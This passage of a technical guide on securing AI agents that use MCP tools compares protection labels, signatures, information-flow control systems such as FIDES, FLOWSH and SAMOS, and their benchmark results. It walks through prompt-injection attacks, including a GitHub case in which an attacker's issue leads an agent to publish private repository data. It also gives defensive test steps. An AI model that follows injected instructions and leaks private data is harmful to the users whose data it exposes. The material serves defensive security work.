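5. Sign a request with a valid key that belongs to somebody else. Backman and colleagues warn that a signature can be mathematically correct and still come from the wrong party.
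6. Send an exact copy of a request at once, then after its expiry time, and then to another machine that runs the same server. None of the copies should trigger the action again. Restart the server and repeat the test, in case it keeps its record of nonces only in memory.
7. If the receiver remembers a fixed number of nonces, send more messages than that within the permitted time, and then repeat the oldest.
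8. Break the connection after the server has acted but before it answers, and let the client retry. The action should happen once. Then reuse the idempotency key with a different body, which the server should refuse.
9. Remove the signature headers entirely. A server that requires signatures should refuse the request. This also catches a check that somebody switched off while debugging, which tests with valid signatures never reveal.
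10. Offer a weaker algorithm than the two sides agreed on, and try a shared-key code where the server expects a digital signature. It should reject both.
11. Let the client connect to a server that signs its messages, then turn signing off at the server. The client should stop. If it only shows a warning, find out who sees the warning when the agent runs unattended.

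## Stating a protection level with a request

Signatures and encryption protect Ana's messages only if both sides use them, and they don't show the receiver how confidential the contents are. When her agent sends her salary to the mortgage broker, it can't request a level of protection or mark the figure as confidential through MCP, which has no field for either. The File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which moves files between computers, gained a way to request a protection level in 1997, and several newer designs for agents are meant to do something similar.

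### Protection levels in FTP

FTP uses one connection for commands and another for files. At first it protected neither, and even passwords travelled as readable text. Horowitz and Lunt (1997), in *FTP Security Extensions*, added commands that let the client and server agree on protection. If TLS provides it, a client that wants Ana's payslip sends commands like these (omitting those that open the file connection):

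```text
AUTH TLS
USER ana
PASS (password)
PBSZ 0
PROT P
RETR payslip-2026-11.pdf
```

`AUTH` names the security mechanism. `PBSZ` sets the largest protected block that either side may send, and with TLS it is always 0 because TLS protects a continuous stream. `PROT` names the protection level for the file connection:

| Code | Name | Protects against alteration | Protects against reading |
|---|---|---|---|
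| C | Clear | No | No |
| S | Safe | Yes | No |
| E | Confidential | No | Yes |
| P | Private | Yes | Yes |

If the client names no level, the connection is Clear. If it does name one, the server replies with a code:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 200 | The server accepts the level |
| 431 | The server can't provide the level at the moment |
| 503 | The client skipped an earlier step |
| 504 | The server doesn't recognise the level |
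| 534 | The server's policy forbids the level |
| 536 | The security mechanism doesn't support the level |

*Securing FTP with TLS* (Ford-Hutchinson, 2005) requires every later file connection to use the accepted level until the two sides agree on another or the session ends. The server can also require a higher level for a particular file. If the client asks for the payslip while the level is still Clear, the server can refuse the transfer with code 534. If the minimum level on IBM's FTP server is set to Private, the server rejects `PROT C`.

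The 1997 design can also wrap individual commands. To protect the request for the payslip, the client encrypts the `RETR` command together with an integrity check, encodes the result as text and sends it after the word `ENC`. The server unwraps the command, checks it and carries it out, then wraps its answer in a reply with code 632. `MIC` and reply 631 protect only against alteration, and `CONF` and reply 633 protect only against reading. TLS makes this wrapping unnecessary because it protects the whole command connection.

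The `PROT` command needs protection, because an attacker who could change `PROT P` to `PROT C` would make the server accept a level the client never requested. Horowitz and Lunt advise servers to require protection for `PROT` and `PBSZ`, but not for `AUTH`, because the client and server have no keys yet at that point. Ford-Hutchinson allows a client to continue unprotected if the server rejects `AUTH`, so an attacker can forge a rejection to make a client set up that way continue without protection.

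### Why an FTP level means something

Each code has one defined meaning, so both sides know what P requires. The server has to answer, so the client knows before it sends a file whether it will get the protection. Either side can refuse to transfer a file at too low a level, and a transfer at level P can't take place unless both sides do their part of the encryption.

FTP's designers defined more levels than people needed. TLS offers only Clear and Private, and IBM's server always rejects level E.

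The protection ends when the file arrives, and the receiving server can then send the readable payslip to anyone. FTP also lets a client tell two servers to exchange a file directly, but the extensions can't protect that transfer because the servers have no way to agree on keys. An agent has a small advantage here because when it moves Ana's salary from the payroll server to the broker, the figure passes through the host, which can keep track of where it came from.

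### Four designs for agents

SEP-1913 would add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP requests and results. *SMCP* adds a `securityContext` block to each tool call. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) gives each agent a signed "passport" that includes a trust level. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and the agent sends it a label with each command.

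| Design | What the level describes | Field | Who sets it | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | The data in a result, and what the session has handled so far | `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint` and others on results; annotations on requests | Server on results, client on requests | The receiver, if it chooses to | Draft |
| SMCP | The task and its data | `riskLevel` and `dataSensitivity` in `securityContext` | Agent | Tool service and a policy engine | Research design; reference implementation planned |
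| MCPS | How thoroughly an authority has verified the sender | `trust_level` in the passport | The authority that issues the passport | Receiver | Individual Internet-Draft |
| FLOWSH | What the agent has read | Context label sent with a command | Host | The shell and its network proxy | Working prototype, with measurements |

These levels cover different things. An MCPS level of L4 shows that an authority has audited the agent, but it doesn't show whether the data is protected. Encryption is outside the scope of Sharif's draft, so an L4 message can contain a salary in plain text. An FTP client that asks for Private is asking only for encryption.

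A summary dated 27 November 2025 on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists the annotations in SEP-1913. The server can label a result with how sensitive the data is, whether it is private, whether it comes from the open world, whether it may involve malicious activity, and where it came from. It can label items separately, for example by marking only one of ten messages in a search result as private. The client can then send this trust information with later requests.

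SEP-1913 was listed as a draft Model Context Protocol proposal in March 2026 and had not entered the specification by late November. The interest group for tool annotations still has on its agenda the more basic question of whether annotations that change between calls belong in the protocol at all. SEP-1913 depends on the answer, because a search tool may return a canteen menu on one call and a salary on the next, and the two need different annotations.

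The GitHub user kapil8811 submitted a Python library for the proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a policy engine, code that carries labels from one tool to the next, and an example clinic server with eight labelled tools. The submission was still open, so the project had not yet adopted the code. The library's tests check that it works as intended but don't measure whether it stops attacks.

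### How a label builds up over a session

SEP-1913's rule for sensitivity is that it can rise during a session but never fall:

new session level = the higher of the old session level and the level of the latest result

Suppose the levels are low, medium and high, and Ana's agent does four things in one session:

| Step | Level of the result | Session level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a colleague's extension | Low | Low |
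| Fetches Ana's payslip | High | High |
| Reads the canteen menu | Low | High |
| Prepares to order lunch from an outside caterer | No result yet | High |

The menu doesn't lower the level because the payslip is still in the model's context, and the model could copy the salary into the lunch order. The true-or-false annotations follow the same principle, so a session that has received private data stays marked private. Similarly, sources are added to the list but never removed.

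The host can now apply a rule such as "ask before sending anything to an outside party once the session is private". It will then ask before sending the lunch order, even if the order contains no private data. If Ana had ordered lunch before fetching the payslip, the host would have sent the order without asking.

A single scale of levels also omits differences between items at the same level. Ana's payslip and her medical certificate may both be "high", but the payroll office should see only the first and the company doctor only the second. The Python library includes categories such as health, financial and personal data. These have no natural order, so a host can't take the higher of two and would have to keep both.

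FLOWSH can handle this case because its labels list who may read the data. They also record whether the data is trusted. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. If Ana and the payroll office may read one file, and Ana and the doctor may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both.

For each command, FLOWSH combines

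shell label = context label ⊔ argument label ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the sites contacted

where ⊔ means combining labels by the rule just described. The context label covers what the agent had read before it wrote the command. The argument label applies only when the command contains stored variables whose contents the main model hasn't seen. FLOWSH adds the last two parts while the command runs, because a short command can start programs that open files it never names.

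FLOWSH then returns the combined label to the agent with the command's output and stores the label with any file that the command creates or changes. A new session that later opens the file gets the same restriction. A host that kept only a session level would lose the restriction if Ana's agent saved her salary to a file and started a new conversation.

### Who acts on the level

Before making an SMCP call, the agent fetches the tool's description, which gives the tool's sensitivity level and who may delegate calls to it. The agent then fills in `securityContext` and sends the request. The tool service passes this information to a policy engine, which permits the call, refuses it or permits it with conditions such as masking some fields. The signed response includes the level and data policy the service applied.

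SMCP's exchange is fairly close to FTP's request and reply, but its values are harder to check. An FTP server can detect whether the file connection is encrypted. The SMCP tool service can verify which agent sent `dataSensitivity: "internal"`, but the paper describes no step that checks this value against the data. The paper also doesn't specify whether the model or the surrounding software fills in the field. The software has to do this, because injected text could otherwise lead the model to set a lower value.

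The service's report of what it applied can also be wrong. In the paper's example, the agent requests revenue, orders and customer losses. The response contains only revenue and orders, but it lists no removed fields and isn't marked as partial. This is probably a mistake in the example, but a client that relied on the report would treat the response as complete.

In SMCP, a tool's description can also state whether the agent may keep the results in long-term memory or use them to train a model. SMCP has no matching field for data the agent sends, so Ana's agent can't tell the broker to use her salary only for this application. The limits the agent can set in the example request cover running time, the number of rows and whether it will accept a partial answer.

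MCPS has a clear refusal. A server should declare the lowest trust level it accepts, and it must reject a client below that level with error -33009. The levels build on one another:

- **L0:** no verification.
- **L1:** the agent signs its messages, and some authority has signed its passport.
- **L2:** the receiver trusts that authority.
- **L3:** tool definitions are signed as well, and the authority has confirmed that the agent controls its web address.
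- **L4:** both sides authenticate each other and check for revoked passports, and the authority has audited the agent's security.

An agent can't raise its own level, because the receiver must treat a self-signed passport as L0, whatever level it claims. The draft is less clear about unknown authorities. In its table of levels, a signature from any authority is enough for L1, but a later rule reduces a passport that claims L4 to L0 if the receiver doesn't know the authority. Receivers should apply the stricter rule to every level.

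A client or server that doesn't support MCPS ignores the extra field and continues as before. This allows gradual adoption, but a sender can't take a normal answer as evidence that the receiver checked anything. Sharif includes a signed record of the negotiation so that the two sides can detect a downgrade. The draft, which Sharif first published in March 2026 and revised in August, describes the design but doesn't test it.

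FLOWSH enforces its labels on the user's machine and doesn't need the remote server's cooperation. It holds back a command's file changes until the command finishes, and it checks each network request before sending it because a sent request can't be undone. In the tested configuration, FLOWSH allows a request if all the data behind it is trusted or if the destination is permitted to read that data. Otherwise it blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user to approve it.

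Under the first condition, confidential data can go anywhere as long as no untrusted text has influenced the session. This stops a hijacked agent but not one that makes a mistake. An operator can remove the condition, but this leads to more approval requests.

### FLOWSH's measurements

FLOWSH is the only one of the four designs with measured results against attacks. Kim and colleagues ran the model GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and calendar entries, and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. For 19 attacks based on the office tasks, they assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the attacker's text. The results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

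The table shows the office tasks. For the last two columns, a simulated approver refused every action that the attack had influenced and allowed all others.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Tasks completed, with approver | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 100% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Typical coding-agent sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
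| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Labels without tracking inside the shell | 0% | 35.3% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| FLOWSH | 0% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

On Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH needed 0.4 requests per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the sandbox that allows everything. FLOWSH completed 67.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 77.5 percent for the sandbox.

Kim and colleagues report these differences as 5.8 and 22.5 times fewer requests. Those ratios slightly overstate FLOWSH's advantage, because the permissive sandbox makes a request before every shell command, including commands that only read. The system in the fourth row is a better comparison because it also tracks labels, though it treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and private. Relative to that system, FLOWSH reduced requests per completed task from 1.8 to 1.2 on office tasks and from 9.4 to 0.4 on Terminal-Bench.

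The results also show that labels that never become less restrictive can prevent FLOWSH from completing ordinary tasks. Without approvals, it completed all 24 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data or only public data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that needed both untrusted and confidential data. With the approver, it completed 21 of those 27, and every approval request on the ordinary office tasks came from this group. Ana's mortgage application would belong to this group if her agent had to read both the broker's website and her payslip.

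A real user would do worse than the simulated approver. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Fewer prompts may help, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH.

The labels in these tests were also correct from the start. The researchers set the file labels to suit each task, a separate program labelled the results from MCP servers, and no attack used a false label. The 0 percent attack success rate therefore shows that the software enforces labels properly, but an operator still has to check whether the labels are right.

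FLOWSH also slows the agent down. A shell command took 0.4 to 1 second instead of less than 0.1, and whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer. FLOWSH doesn't support programs that keep running in the background after a command ends, which caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with the approver.

### False labels and labels that nobody obeys

The main objection to these designs is that a server can put a false label on a result and that the receiver of a labelled request can ignore the label.

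SEP-1913's rule limits what a false result label can do. If a hostile server marks its answer "low" after Ana's agent has fetched her payslip, the session stays high, so the server can't lower the level to allow a leak. But if the server that supplies the sensitive data labels it "low", the session's level never rises. A mail server whose developer forgot to add labels would have the same effect if the host treated a missing label as low. A hostile server can also mark everything "high", which would make the host block harmless calls or ask Ana so often that she stopped reading the prompts.

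A label on a request is weaker still, because the client can't check what a server does with data after receiving it. If the broker's server ignores "confidential" and sells the salary figure, Ana's agent can't detect it. An FTP client, by contrast, can detect that a server isn't encrypting, because the transfer fails.

The usual reply is that labels still help inside an organisation. If Ana's company runs the host, the payroll server and the expenses server, it can define what each level means, make all three programs follow the definition and inspect them afterwards. If an outside company runs one of the servers, a gateway controlled by Ana's company can act on the label before the request leaves. The software vendor Stacklok argues that trustworthy annotations let such a gateway consider all the tools in a session together, without assuming the worst about each one.

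I find this reply convincing, but it changes what the label on a request is for. A gateway can block a "high" request to the broker even if the broker doesn't understand the label. The host could make the same decision by comparing the session's level with the server's clearance. Sending the label outside the organisation helps only if the receiver has agreed to act on it, for example in a contract that lets Ana's company audit the broker.

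### What a label reveals to a hostile server

A label can give an attacker information that the rest of the request doesn't contain. Suppose Ana's agent asks a weather service about New York after fetching her payslip. The city isn't sensitive, but a request marked "high" and "private" shows the service that the agent is holding something valuable. If the request also listed the session's sources, the service could learn that Ana's agent had just used payroll and clinic servers.

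SMCP's example request reveals more. To fetch one quarter's sales figures, the agent sends the analyst's user ID and role, its own ID, the risk level, the name of the company's policy, and identifiers for the session, the task and the chain of calls. The chain identifier stays the same for every tool used in a task, so that an auditor can follow the task from start to finish. Two servers that compare their records can also use it to follow the task. An MCPS passport contains a fixed identifier, which could let servers recognise the same agent over a longer period.

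FLOWSH avoids most of this because its labels stay on the user's machine. The other designs could reduce the exposure by sending an outside server only the label of the data in that request, and by giving each server a different identifier that only the company can link to the others. A host can work out the label for a single request only if it tracks which data went into the arguments. If it tracks only the session, the safest choice is to remove the label before sending the request to a server that hasn't agreed to act on the label.

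A server's reply can also reveal what it supports. Horowitz and Lunt let an FTP server that forbids a security mechanism answer as if it didn't recognise the mechanism's name, so the client can't learn whether the server supports it. An agent's server could hide its policy in the same way, but an honest client would then find it harder to tell a forbidden level from a misspelled one.

### Checks for missing, lowered and unrecognised levels

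These are best run on test systems with invented data. Before running them, it helps to write down what each level requires, who sets it, who enforces it and what a refusal looks like. If nobody can refuse a request because of its level, the level is better treated as a hint.

1. **Missing on a request.** Leave the level out. The receiver should refuse the request or apply its strictest rule. Check the configured default as well. In FLOWSH's example configuration, an agent that sends no label counts as trusted and public, which is the least restrictive value.
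2. **Missing on a result.** Connect a server that doesn't label its results, and have it return an invented salary. The host should not treat the salary as public.
3. **Lowered on the way.** At a test gateway, change "high" to "low" in a signed request. The receiver should reject it. If it doesn't, the signature doesn't cover the level.
4. **Lowered by a later result.** Return a low result, then a high one, then another low one. The next request should still count as high. Repeat the test after the host has shortened the conversation, restarted, or handed the task to another agent.
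5. **Lowered through a file.** Save the high result to a file and open it in a new session. The level should come back with it.
6. **Lowered by the model.** Put a sentence in a test document stating that all the data in the session is public. The level should stay the same, because the host's code should set it without asking the model.
7. **Unrecognised.** Send a misspelled level, and then one from another organisation's scheme. The receiver should refuse both and not fall back to its lowest level. With MCPS, present a passport that claims L4 from an unknown authority. A server that requires L1 or higher should answer with -33009.
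8. **Refused.** Ask for a level that the server can't provide. The client should stop or ask the user, and should never try again at a lower level by itself.
9. **Accepted but not applied.** If the server reports that it applied a level, look for evidence in the network traffic, the stored data or the fields of the response.
10. **Sent too far.** Record a request to an outside server. Look for user names, the names of other servers, and identifiers that also appear in requests to somebody else.

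## Keeping protected data away from the wrong tools

A label on Ana's payslip protects it only if a program checks the label before the data goes anywhere. How much checking the agent needs depends on what else it can do in the same session.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image that an attacker can influence
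- a way to send data out

The untrusted content supplies the instruction, and the third capability provides a way to send the stolen data out. This kind of theft fails if Ana's agent lacks any one of the three. But the third is hard to rule out, because any web request a tool makes can carry data, and so can a link that Ana clicks in the agent's answer.

MCP makes it easy to assemble all three by accident, since users connect servers from many sources. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which a calendar event contained the attacker's text, and a tool that runs code on the user's machine provided a way to send data out. Reviewing either tool alone wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the risk came from combining them in one session.

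### The GitHub case

A single server can supply all three capabilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub's official MCP server, using repositories set up for the purpose:

1. The user has a public repository, where anyone may report a problem as an "issue", and several private ones. The user's agent can reach them all.
2. An attacker posts an issue that contains instructions for the agent.
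3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
4. The model reads the attacker's issue, fetches material from the private repositories and puts it into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone can read it.

The disclosed data included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. Nobody had tampered with the server or its tool definitions, and every call used the user's valid permission. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow".

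Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by changing its server. GitHub's server handled every call in this attack, so it could have detected the order of the calls, but it had no access to the user's request. If the model had sent the data out through another company's server, GitHub's server would have received only the read calls.

Several narrower remedies each remove part of the combination. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This stops the attack, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need two. GitHub (2025) now scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and blocks them. The scan would probably miss other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that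 shows the agent only content from people with an explicit relationship to the project. This would hide the attacker's issue, but it would also hide every legitimate bug report from a stranger.

### Labels, clearances and one rule

Information-flow control replaces these special cases with a general rule, which software outside the model enforces. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it, the system labels each piece of data the agent takes in, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before each tool call.

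In the version that Aun and colleagues use, a label is a set of tags, and so is a clearance. Item x may go to destination d only if

label(x) ⊆ clearance(d)

which means that the destination's clearance includes every tag on the item. Say Ana's payslip has the tag "hr" and an invoice has the tag "finance". A scanning service with clearance for "finance" may receive the invoice but not the payslip. A summary of both documents has both tags, so the scanning service may not receive that either. Public data has no tags and may go anywhere.

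Unlike Enclawed's clearance check, this rule takes account of what each call contains.

Tags like these protect confidentiality. A second kind of label records whether data is trustworthy, so that a stranger's text can't trigger an action that needs a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) traces the two kinds to older security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. The GitHub case violates both models, since a stranger's issue caused a write that made private data public.

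The second step, passing labels on, is difficult with language models. Ordinary software can often track which inputs went into an output, but any part of a model's context may affect the next word it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts to label separately as an open challenge. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read.

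### Blocking the private read

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, which applies information-flow control at a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data, because labelling data in detail is hard at scale. Each tool's developer or the administrator gives it one label for the sources it reads and another for the places it writes to, each either high or low. Optional annotations list the files, network addresses and programs the tool needs.

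In the GitHub case, the gateway works like this:

1. The agent lists the issues in the public repository. The gateway marks the session low.
2. The model reads the attacker's issue and tries to open a file in a private repository.
3. Private repositories are high, so the gateway blocks the read.

The private data never enters the model's context. In effect, SAMOS treats the session as a destination with low clearance.

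GitHub's tool for reading files can open both public and private repositories, so one fixed label can't describe it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a label with each file, or that the server could offer separate tools for public and private files. If the tool returns a label, the gateway receives it only after the server has read the file, but the gateway can still withhold the answer from the model. If the tools are separate, the server has to make sure that the public tool can't open private files.

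The thesis states that each tool call updates the session's level, but if a private read simply raised the level to high, the gateway would have no reason to block the read. An implementer would have to resolve this ambiguity. The thesis also doesn't work through the opposite order, where the agent reads private files before the attacker's issue and the gateway would have to stop the public write.

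The evidence for SAMOS is this one case study, which does not report how many attacks or legitimate tasks were blocked. SAMOS starts a session whenever a client connects, but MCP has since dropped protocol sessions, so a current gateway would need the host to indicate which calls belong to the same conversation.

### Allowing the read and blocking the write

Microsoft stops the same attack later, when the agent tries to post publicly. Once the agent has read the untrusted public issue and the private file, its context is both untrusted and private. An agent in that state may not post to a public channel.

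| What the agent does, in order | SAMOS | Microsoft's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public issue, writes to the public repository | Allows both | Allows both |
| Reads a public issue, reads private code, answers the user | Blocks the private read | Allows everything |
| Reads a public issue, reads private code, writes to the public repository | Blocks the private read | Allows both reads, blocks the write |

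The second row is a common task for a developer checking whether a reported bug also affects the company's own code. SAMOS blocks it even though it would leak no data. Ntousakis plans to handle mixed tasks in future work by giving a second agent its own session.

Microsoft's rule allows the task, so it has to cover every channel through which data can leave. The private code is already in the context, and it can leak through a web search or an image link if the software doesn't treat these as such channels. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Its experimental version for GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server and doesn't support other MCP servers yet. For now, an agent with several servers is therefore safer with the early block, if its users can do without mixed tasks.

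The rule against public posts also doesn't protect private repositories from damage. An issue written by an attacker could still lead the agent to change private code, unless a second policy stops untrusted data from triggering important actions.

GitHub's server can now attach the labels if the client turns the feature on. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. The server doesn't enforce these labels. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a separate service does. Content in a private repository isn't always trustworthy, because an employee may paste a customer's email into a private issue, and the email could contain an attacker's text.

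Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that attach none. To use it, someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that determines their labels, and write or choose a policy.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Microsoft's work builds on FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. FIDES attaches labels to every message, tool call, argument and result. The context label combines the labels of everything the main model has read. Before each call, FIDES can apply two policies:

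- **Consequential actions.** An important call may go ahead only if both the call and its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** A call that sends data may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

A single untrusted email could make the main model's whole context untrusted, which would block every later important tool call. So when a result would worsen the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and answer questions about it. This design borrows from Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern.

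Here is how FIDES could check Ana's latest emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar:

1. The mail tool returns three emails. FIDES puts their text into a variable.
2. The second model reads the variable and may answer only yes or no to the question whether there is a meeting request.
3. The main model sees the answer. A single yes or no leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction.
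4. The second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing what is in it.

The policy has to make an exception for the yes-or-no answer, which still comes from untrusted text. An attacker could make the answer or the date wrong, so Ana might get a false meeting in her calendar, but the email couldn't make the agent forward her payslip.

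FIDES tracks where data moves, but it doesn't track what the agent's actions reveal. If the agent books a room only when Ana's salary is above some figure, anyone who can see the booking learns something about her salary. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every visible action after a private read.

### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there were no attacks.

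| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both agents. Even without the checks, hiding text in variables cut successful attacks from 152 to 21. With the checks on, hiding text let the agent complete more tasks in every setting except travel. On a simple average of the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42 percent and FIDES with checks 50 percent, so FIDES recovered about a fifth of the loss. With the reasoning model o1, its lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

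Some of the tasks lost under the policy can't be done both safely and automatically. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3 percent from hiding text without policy checks, while the GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points. The smaller number may come from o1, but the introduction doesn't specify the model.

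There are also two reasons to read the zeros in the table with caution. First, the benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them by hand. In this review they excluded, among other cases, actions that their policy allows and attacks that only changed a text, such as a summary. A user who relies on the summary might still count such an attack as successful. Second, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every field the attacks used, whereas an operator has to label data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

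### Fewer approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like this one are unfair to FIDES because they leave out how often each agent has to interrupt a person. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in these comparisons, but careful users make it ask before every important action.

The Prudentia agent adds three things to FIDES. The model can see the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. It must justify revealing a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which makes the data trusted from then on. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

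On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. It needed none on WASP, another benchmark, but that result is less impressive because WASP's tasks never require the agent to choose its actions based on hidden data.

Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions with no attack under way and assumed that the person would approve each one. Their count doesn't measure the risk that Ana endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction in it, in which case FIDES treats the instruction as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent of endorsement for confidentiality, a general permission to share private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation.

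Other researchers are trying to make the labels less restrictive. *APPA* (2026) describes an approach that gives an output only the labels of the inputs that seem to have influenced it. *APPA* itself keeps the cautious labels and instead changes the software that checks each action.

### What a check at the point of transfer misses

A design with less overhead checks labels only when the agent explicitly moves data from one tool to another. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests what this design misses, using a benchmark from June 2026 that was revised in November.

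Liu defines eight rules for software that carries out an agent's calls. For example, a tool's description can't grant permission, and a user's approval can't replace a missing permission. Liu wrote two programs that enforce all eight, a central runtime called HCP and a simpler gateway. Both stopped all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks, while a set-up with ordinary connection checks let 11 violations through. Liu takes the matching results as a sign that the rules matter more than the architecture, but Liu wrote both programs to the same rules, so they were likely to match.

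A tool's output stays in the runtime, and the agent gets a handle for it. Under one of the rules, when the agent passes the handle to another tool, the runtime compares the data's label with the kinds of data that the tool accepts. This blocked personal data from reaching a tool that didn't accept it. But when the agent read the data in full and passed the same text as an ordinary argument, the text went through because the label was attached only to the handle.

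Liu then repeated such transfers with real MCP servers on an isolated network. In the table, "permission" means the software checks only whether the agent may use the tool and destination. With a "session budget", the software blocks the agent from sending data outside after a sensitive read. With "handles", either sensitive data moves only through labelled transfers or the agent can't read it at all.

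| What the agent tries | Permission | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a web destination | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret it already knows as text | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label to a file | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Works | Refused | Works |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Works | Refused | Works |

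The session budget doesn't depend on content, so it blocks text the model has already read, but it also blocks the unrelated note. Handles are more precise, but they protect only what the model has never read. Sealing sensitive data so that the agent can't read it also stops the agent from showing it to the user, so the agent couldn't tell Ana what she earned in November.

Liu's tests with live models add little about these transfers. The attacker's text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 attack sessions, but the model never acted on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four attacks without controls, but each of the two programs blocked all its attempts when in use. In a follow-up, none of three other models attempted the attacker's goal.

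The controls interfered with ordinary work. In the follow-up without attacks, success fell from 68 of 69 sessions to 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. The permissions came from the benchmark's solutions, so the agent could fail by choosing a reasonable title or date that differed from the solution's.

### A tool that leaks to a permitted destination

The designs described so far assume that the tool is honest. The signed tool that Aun and colleagues built violated this assumption by carrying data from earlier calls into later requests to an approved address.

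A dishonest tool can also leak data within a single call. Suppose Ana gives a document tool her invoice to scan and her payslip for comparison. The agent is allowed to see both, but the outside scanning service is allowed to see only the invoice. A hidden routine in the tool can copy the payslip into the scanning request. Restarting the tool between calls wouldn't prevent this, because the tool receives both documents in the same call.

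Labels on the tool's answers don't solve this either. FIDES sets an answer's label mainly from the tool and the current call, so if the tool repeats data it stored from an earlier call, the label will be wrong. Aun and colleagues tested this on CaMeL, a similar system. A tool's second answer repeated a private email from the first, and CaMeL labelled it public and let the agent send it to an outsider. The test required an operator to wrongly declare that the tool had no side effects.

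### One copy for each destination

The remedy that Aun and colleagues propose, germline execution, limits what the tool can see and doesn't require anybody to judge its code:

1. The host starts the tool once, before it has received any user data, and keeps this clean process.
2. For each call, the host compares the labels of the data with the clearances of the tool's declared destinations and of the agent.
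3. It makes a separate copy of the clean process for each group that may see the same data, and gives each copy only that data.
4. A broker, a trusted program between the copies and the network, delivers a request only from the copy that serves that destination.
5. The host deletes the copies. Anything a tool needs to remember goes into storage outside them, with a label.

In the example, one copy gets only the invoice and contacts the scanning service. Another gets both the invoice and the payslip and answers the agent, but the broker never delivers its requests to the scanning service. The hidden routine for stealing the payslip still runs, but the copy that can reach the service doesn't have the payslip.

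The main test ran 51 attack cases three times each, for 153 runs. Each protected document contained a random marker, and a leak meant that the marker reached a destination not cleared to receive it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 74.5% |
| Also labels on the tool's answers | 70.6% |
| Also limits on files and addresses | 33.3% |
| Also a fresh process for each call | 9.8% |
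| One clean copy per call, with all the data | 5.9% |
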